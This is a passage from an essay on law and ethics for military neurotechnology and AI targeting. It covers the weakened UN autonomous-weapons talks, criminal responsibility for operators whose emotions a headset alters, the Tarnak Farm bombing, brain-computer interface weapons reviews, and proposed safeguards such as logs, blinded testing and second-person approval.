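States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for years, and a group of government experts has been drafting a possible basis for a treaty. In September 2026, the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that they also removed requirements that systems work predictably and reliably and that ethics be taken into account. The changes came on the last day, in a closed meeting where the two countries had about ten lawyers each and smaller delegations could not keep up.

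Predictability and reliability are the first conditions on Roff and Moyes's list, so the experts' text lost some of the least controversial parts of the concept. The requirement for human review mattered more for operators. It would have given other states a basis for asking how long a review took and what the reviewer could see, although a state could still have claimed that a 20-second check like the one the Lavender officer described was a review.

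Halfway through the convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed through the last night. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three both that phrase and the word "negotiate" were gone. On 21 November, the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an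 instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. Løvold supports a treaty and calls the outcome a setback, but his account of the wording still shows how little the states committed to.

During the week, delegates had also discussed whether the instrument should mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Existing law requires those who plan and carry out attacks to verify targets and take precautions, but it sets no standard for their emotional state. An instrument that only restated that law would leave each armed force to decide whether an operator may approve a strike while a device is calming her. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules on AI weapons will now have to pursue them outside the convention.

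## Who answers for the act, and what limits have been proposed?

If the passenger in the truck turns out to be a child, several people will have contributed to the death. The analyst approved the strike, her commander ordered her to wear the headset, and an engineer set the anxiety level at which the current switches on. The law of armed conflict and international criminal law have rules for dividing responsibility among them, but those rules are mostly based on the assumption that nobody has altered the minds of the people involved.

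### The rules for attacking the truck

The main treaty rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, though they accept many of its core rules as customary law.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim at fighters and military objects but not at civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. The driver may therefore be a lawful target even if his passenger is not. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The analyst has to take a child in the truck into account, though the child's presence does not automatically make the strike unlawful.

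The rule on precautions requires people who plan or decide on attacks to do what is feasible to verify the target. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. This rule matters most for what the analyst does next, because the passenger got in twenty seconds into the final minute.

The treaty also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Lawyers usually judge this by what a reasonable person would have concluded from the available information. If only the operator's own doubt counted, a commander could weaken the rule by issuing headsets that reduce it. A small figure on the video gives a reasonable person grounds for doubt, even if the analyst's own doubt has faded. But a court applies this standard after the strike, so it can't make her hesitate beforehand.

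Soldiers must refuse orders that are manifestly (obviously) unlawful. The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) warns that a drug that removes a soldier's inhibitions might also leave the soldier unable to judge whether an order is lawful. Koenigs and colleagues' study of patients with frontal brain damage suggests that a soldier with blunted emotions might still refuse to shoot prisoners but would judge hard cases differently. Orders in such cases are rarely obviously unlawful.

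### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A breach of these rules is not always a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must normally prove intent and knowledge. The United States, Israel, Russia and China are not parties to the statute, but it is the most widely accepted statement of how international law treats a defendant's state of mind.

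Calming the analyst's fear would not remove her intent, because she would still mean to kill the driver and know what a missile does. Lowering her doubt could matter more. To convict her of launching a disproportionate attack, prosecutors would have to prove she knew it would cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. If she honestly took the passenger for an adult fighter, she did not know that. The court's judges have generally held that recklessness is not enough, so ignoring an obvious risk might not make her guilty. A device that suppressed doubt could therefore cause more wrongful deaths and make it harder to convict anyone for them.

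The analyst might also argue that the headset had impaired her. Article 31 of the statute excuses a person whose intoxication destroyed her capacity to understand or control what she was doing. The excuse does not apply if she chose to become intoxicated and knew that she was likely to commit a crime as a result, or disregarded that risk. An operator who took a drug under orders would have a good argument that her intoxication was not voluntary. But she would also have to show that the drug had destroyed her capacity, and a calm person who can describe the truck, the passenger and the missile has not lost it. At most, her altered state might reduce her sentence.

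It is unclear whether an electric current counts as intoxication. In a poster that UNIDIR published with Kori's *Neuro Risk Impact Assessment (NRIA)*, Niveditha Sasi Kumar points out that existing defences were written without impairment caused by technology in mind. She also notes that it would be hard to prove afterwards that a device had manipulated someone, because it might leave no trace.

An order to wear the headset would not excuse the strike either. The statute's rule on superior orders concerns orders to commit the act itself, and the order to wear the headset left the analyst free to refuse to approve the strike. Even an order to strike would excuse a war crime only if the analyst had a legal duty to obey it, the analyst did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful.

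Her commander could also be responsible under Article 28, which makes commanders answerable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Sasi Kumar argues that commanders cannot reliably predict how technology will alter their subordinates' behaviour. Unpredictability is a weak excuse for a commander who issued an untested device, since testing could have made its effects more predictable.

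The larger difficulty is that Article 28 requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the headset left the analyst without the knowledge that the crime requires, her commander may have no crime to answer for. A commander who deliberately used calmed operators to kill civilians could still be guilty of committing the crime through them. One who was merely careless might escape conviction under the statute but could still be punished under national military law. The state would remain responsible for the acts of its armed forces whatever the analyst felt, and might owe compensation.

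### The bombing at Tarnak Farm

In the best-known case of this kind, a defence lawyer blamed a drug the military had issued. On the night of 17 April 2002, Canadian soldiers were practising with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a range near Kandahar in Afghanistan. Major Harry Schmidt and Major William Umbach were flying two American F-16s home after a long patrol, and had taken amphetamines that the US Air Force supplied to counter fatigue. They saw the gunfire but did not know about the exercise.

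Fox News' *Pilot who bombed Canadians has pay docked* gives the timing from the cockpit recording. Schmidt asked for permission to fire his cannon, and an air controller told him to hold fire. Four seconds later, he said he seemed to be under artillery fire and was attacking in self-defence. He released a 500-pound laser-guided bomb 39 seconds after the controller's instruction, killing four Canadians and injuring eight.

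Canada's Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry (2002) concluded that the immediate fault lay with the two pilots and that the soldiers on the ground had done nothing to cause the attack. The soldiers' weapons could not have threatened the aircraft at that altitude. The board accepted that the pilots had mistaken the gunfire for a threat, but found that what they did next broke published procedures and their commander's directions. The published summary, which is partly redacted, does not mention amphetamines. A separate coalition board, co-led by an American and a Canadian general, also blamed the pilots, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*.

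The Air Force first charged both men with manslaughter and assault. It later dropped the charges against Umbach, reprimanded him for leadership failures and let him retire. It reduced the charge against Schmidt to dereliction of duty, and he accepted a hearing before a general instead of a court-martial, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In July 2004, Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson found him guilty, reprimanded him and docked him nearly $5,700 in pay.

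Carlson wrote that Schmidt had become impatient, should have flown out of danger and had lied about acting in self-defence. Schmidt's lawyer, Charles Gittins, said Schmidt was a scapegoat for commanders who had planned badly. According to The Washington Times (2004), Gittins also accused the Air Force of punishing Schmidt to placate an ally. Gittins had argued publicly that the amphetamine might have impaired Schmidt's judgment, but an Air Force lawyer said Gittins presented no evidence about the pills at the hearing.

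The case therefore didn't establish whether the drug contributed to the bombing, or whether it would have reduced Schmidt's guilt if it had. Impatience is a plausible effect of a stimulant, but pilots who have taken nothing can also be impatient. To show that the drug caused Schmidt's impatience, Gittins would have needed evidence of how Schmidt made similar decisions with and without it. Even that evidence would probably not have satisfied a test like the Rome Statute's. Schmidt explained what he was doing over the radio and guided a bomb to its target, so he had not lost the capacity to understand or control his actions.

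The proceedings also did not settle the Air Force's responsibility. The Air Force had supplied the drug, and the pilots had not received information that could have prevented their mistake. A hearing on whether one pilot neglected his duty was a poor way to examine either issue.

### Koecke's two interfaces

A weapons review should prevent harm that prosecution can only address afterward. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) applies this rule to brain-computer interfaces that fire weapons. Koecke imagines a soldier using a neural implant to remotely control a ground robot with a machine gun and a camera.

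With an active interface, the soldier studies the scene, chooses a target and imagines pressing a button with his right hand. The computer recognizes the resulting brain activity and fires. With a reactive interface, he watches a rapid series of images, each lasting a fifth to half a second. When he sees what looks like a target, his brain responds before he is aware of it, and the computer treats that response as a command to fire. Although he can disconnect at any time, he cannot stop a shot before he knows he has triggered it.

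Koecke first has to show that Article 36 applies. In her view, the soldier remains a combatant but also becomes part of a weapon system, because the gun can't fire without signals from his brain. The whole system, she says, is then a "means of warfare", which states must review. She rejects some scholars' proposal to treat all soldiers as weapons for review, because it would reduce people to instruments, and cites Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner's *Soldier 2.0* (2016) among its critics.

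She finds the active interface lawful because the soldier can hesitate and look around, as he could with any remote weapon, but he has no such chance with the reactive interface. She borrows an example from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon because a wolf has taken one of his goats. A soldier who kept watching might work out why the man fired, but his first involuntary response would probably be to the rifle.

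Koecke considers the argument that testing could make the reactive interface safe. An armed force could put the soldier in a simulator, record his involuntary responses and ask him afterwards what he would have decided consciously. If the two nearly always matched, he might not need a veto. She cites a 2017 experiment in which people had to pick out figures with guns and spare those without. The median error rate was between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up.

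As with the stress monitor's false alarms, such error rates can make most shots mistakes when targets are rare. If 5 of 100 people in view were armed and the system made the wrong choice for 10% of both groups, about two-thirds of its shots would be at unarmed people. Some of the armed people might be herders rather than fighters.

Koecke's main objection is that the law requires constant care to spare civilians, and an armed force can't satisfy this duty with a test before deployment if it then ignores a feasible way to reduce the risk. Here, the feasible alternative is to let the same soldier decide consciously. The objection does not depend on a particular error rate. Koecke also argues that the need for speed could not justify the reactive interface, because a ban would bind both sides, leaving neither at a disadvantage, and because an armed force cannot speed up a battle and then use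 the speed as an excuse.

She then applies a test by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, which requires that a soldier understand the system, be able to decide when to use it, and be able to supervise it and abort an attack. Training and testing could meet the first two requirements, but the reactive interface leaves no time to abort. Koecke concludes that the interface is unlawful from the outset, in any operation.

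### How far the argument reaches

Koecke's argument is convincing against the design she describes, which is unlawful because it turns the soldier's involuntary response directly into a shot. A small change would avoid her objection. If the computer detected the response, highlighted the target and waited for the soldier to confirm, he would have his veto, and the interface would be a fast way of directing his attention.

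Her claim that the conscious soldier will do at least as well is plausible but needs testing. A soldier who wants revenge might spare someone in the first half-second and then talk himself into firing. The point about equal disadvantage is weaker, because an enemy can break a legal ban. It isn't essential, though, since a state must protect civilians even when its enemy does not.

Koecke acknowledges a more basic objection from some lawyers, who would apply the duty to take precautions only to particular attacks, not to the review of a weapon before anyone uses it. On their view, a state could lawfully develop and buy the reactive interface, but commanders would have to take constant care whenever they used it. She defends her broader reading as a cautious, good-faith interpretation, and leaves criminal responsibility for acts triggered by thought to later research.

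The analyst's headset does not fit her argument neatly. The missile doesn't need it to fire, so a government lawyer could argue that Article 36 doesn't cover it. The headset might still be covered under the French committee's approach, which would treat an augmentation as a method of warfare if its use was an integral part of offensive capabilities. An armed force that required every analyst to wear a headset while approving strikes might meet that description. A decision aid is easier to bring under Article 36, since Koecke cites legal scholars who would review systems that analyse or propose targets.

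Even if a state reviewed the headset, the headset would pass the part of Koecke's test that the reactive interface fails, because the analyst still has forty seconds to refuse the strike. But the current affects whether she wants to refuse. A right to veto protects the passenger only if something prompts the analyst to use it, and Koecke's test does not cover this.

Her argument about precautions extends to the headset more easily. If testing showed that an operator spared more civilians without the headset, taking it off would be a feasible precaution. If another operator was so frightened without it that she spared fewer, the same reasoning would favour leaving it on. The headset could therefore be lawful for one operator and unlawful for another, which is awkward because states usually review each weapon only once.

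Mantellassi and Madziwa raise further problems, drawing on Lubell and Al-Khateeb's *Cyborg Soldiers* (2022). An operator might be unable to tell a machine's input from her own thoughts, which would make it harder to decide who was responsible for what she did. An enemy who attacked her implant might also injure her in unpredictable ways, possibly after she had stopped fighting and the law protected her. Mantellassi and Madziwa describe all these legal problems as theoretical for now.

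### Consent and refusal

Civilians can normally refuse a medical intervention, but soldiers have less freedom. The French committee treats consent as the general rule but allows commanders to override it in justified cases that the armed forces have formally defined. French soldiers already have to accept vaccinations and malaria treatment, but they may refuse drugs that alter alertness. They seem to be free to refuse in practice, since 37% of the French air force pilots in the 2011 air campaign over Libya did not take slow-release caffeine, despite flying at night.

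A device could be harder to refuse if it became a condition of the job. The committee warns of "implicit coercion", in which soldiers accept an augmentation because comrades or superiors expect it. It also recommends that soldiers with the same qualifications and mission should generally receive the same augmentation, to keep units cohesive. That advice could add to the pressure, because an analyst who declined the headset would be the exception in her unit.

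Even when commanders override consent, the committee wants soldiers to be told the risks explicitly, with a record that they were told and long-term follow-up. This is difficult with a closed-loop device, because the analyst might agree to wear the headset in January and not know in March that it had intervened during a particular strike. An indicator light would alert her, but it might also distract her or lead her to distrust a justified calm.

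The analyst's consent does not protect the passenger either. A surgical patient bears most of the risk he accepts, but an operator who agrees to feel less doubt passes much of the risk to people who have not consented. Armed forces therefore need limits that also apply to operators who volunteer.

### The French red lines

The French committee has proposed some of the clearest limits. According to *Yes to Iron Man, No to Spiderman!* (Bourgois, 2021), the armed forces ministry asked for the committee's opinion in January 2020 and published it that December. The committee supports research on augmentation, partly because it fears France could fall behind. But it would prohibit any augmentation likely to reduce the controlled use of force or cause a "loss of humaneness". It would also prohibit cognitive augmentation that affects the free will a soldier must have when firing, and any augmentation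 whose effects researchers have not studied first.

The committee warns, for example, against substances that prevent a soldier from feeling fear, compassion or doubt, because they could turn the soldier into "a mere technician of death". It adds that a soldier who misjudges danger may put comrades at risk, so its objection extends beyond harm to civilians.

The boundary is still unclear, because the committee does not say how much a drug may reduce stress before it also removes the fear or doubt that a soldier needs. The committee considered an implant that would release an anti-stress substance whenever stress rose too high, which would be a closed-loop system for emotion. It says no such implant was available to civilians or the French armed forces. It also lists stress-reducing substances taken by mouth, which the forces already had. It recommends none of these, but it does not rule out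 reducing stress.

The red lines apply only to augmentations, such as implants and drugs, that cross what the committee calls the body barrier. The committee excludes virtual-reality headsets, drone cockpits and digital battle stations, though it accepts that these may also affect a soldier's discernment. The opinion would therefore not cover a decision aid that reassured the analyst until she stopped checking. Her headset is a borderline case, because it needs no surgery but sends current into her brain.

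The committee also considers neurofeedback peripheral because it is non-invasive and soldiers take part knowingly. The second reason does not hold for decoded neurofeedback, which could weaken an operator's reaction to injured children without her knowledge. A rule based on how a technology affects judgment would cover this case better than one based on whether it enters the body.

### International proposals

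UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Shortly before, Mantellassi and Madziwa wrote that the norms emerging from UNESCO and other bodies are for civilian use and that war may need equivalent ones. They think military developers should follow the civilian principles in the meantime.

They also set out options for arms control. States could restrict exports of neurotechnologies with strong military uses, as the United States and the European Union have begun to consider. Export controls might slow the spread of a device, but they would not limit what an armed force did to its own operators, and badly drafted controls could keep medical implants from patients. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons could cover drugs or toxins used as weapons against the mind, but not an electrical current that calms a willing analyst,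 because it is neither a drug nor a toxin.

The talks on autonomous weapons are a more natural place for rules on operators. Mantellassi and Madziwa suggest that diplomats might have to reconsider what human control means when a neural interface connects a person to a weapon. One rule could require states to disclose whether they alter operators' mental states during attacks. Another could forbid the practice without evidence that it protects civilians. Neither would require diplomats to agree on how much fear an operator should feel. But negotiators have struggled to keep even a basic requirement for human review, so national rules are likely to come sooner.

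Kori, a public policy specialist, proposes that armed forces carry out an assessment modelled on environmental impact assessments before deploying neurotechnology. It would cover the operator's autonomy and well-being, compliance with humanitarian law, and human control, among other subjects. Checklists, risk registers and plans to reduce the risks would give auditors a record to inspect. The proposal has an advantage over Article 36, because an armed force could assess a headset without first deciding whether it was part of a weapon. But a completed checklist would offer little protection if nobody had measured how the device changed operators' decisions.

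### Logs, tests and a second person

Some safeguards don't require a treaty. A device could record the time of each intervention, the strength of the current, the reading that triggered it and a copy of what was on the screen. Investigators could then see that the current had switched on just after the passenger got in and a few seconds before the analyst approved the strike. This would address part of the evidence problem that Sasi Kumar raises. Investigators at Tarnak Farm had a second-by-second record of what Schmidt said and did, but no comparable record of how the drug was affecting him.

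A log can't show that the current caused the approval. Comparing strikes with and without an intervention wouldn't show this either, because the headset switches on when the analyst is anxious, and those cases may differ from the others. The log would also contain intimate data. If commanders used it to decide promotions, operators would have a reason to hide their distress or tamper with the sensors, so an independent body should hold the log.

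To measure the device's effect, an armed force would have to test operators in a simulator, and it should switch between real and sham current at random without telling the operator which she was receiving. Suppose the current raised one operator's rate of wrongful approvals from 5% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to show her about 430 proposals that she ought to reject in each condition. At a minute each, these would take more than 14 hours, and the test would also have to include proposals that she ought to approve.

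Testing twenty operators as a group would require less than an hour of such cases from each, but would mainly reveal the average effect. That average could be zero if the device helped ten frightened operators and harmed ten who had good reason to be uneasy. A reasonable compromise would be to test groups first, then spend longer on the operators whose results changed most. Simulated strikes also involve no real deaths, so good results would justify a cautious trial more than routine use.

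Another safeguard is to require approval from a second person who is not using the device. In the earlier example of the monitor that learned to suppress hesitation, operators approved 9 of 15 wrong proposals with the current on and 3 with it off. If the second person made independent mistakes at the lower rate, fewer than 2 of those 9 would get past both people. If both people found the same proposals convincing, as many as 3 would get through, the same number as if the second person had decided alone.

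The colleague would need to judge the proposal before seeing the analyst's answer, and have the authority to stop the strike without anyone else's agreement. The armed force would also have to decide who counts as unmodified. Excluding anyone who takes an antidepressant or has an implant for depression would intrude on medical privacy and could discourage soldiers from seeking treatment. It would be fairer to exclude only people whose mental state the armed force is altering for the task, and to test everyone's judgment the same way.

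When there is no time to involve a second person, an armed force could design the headset to switch off as soon as a proposal appears. This would prevent the current from responding to the passenger, though an effect from earlier in the shift might persist. Switching it off would not undo training that had changed the analyst's reactions weeks before, so her judgment would still need testing.
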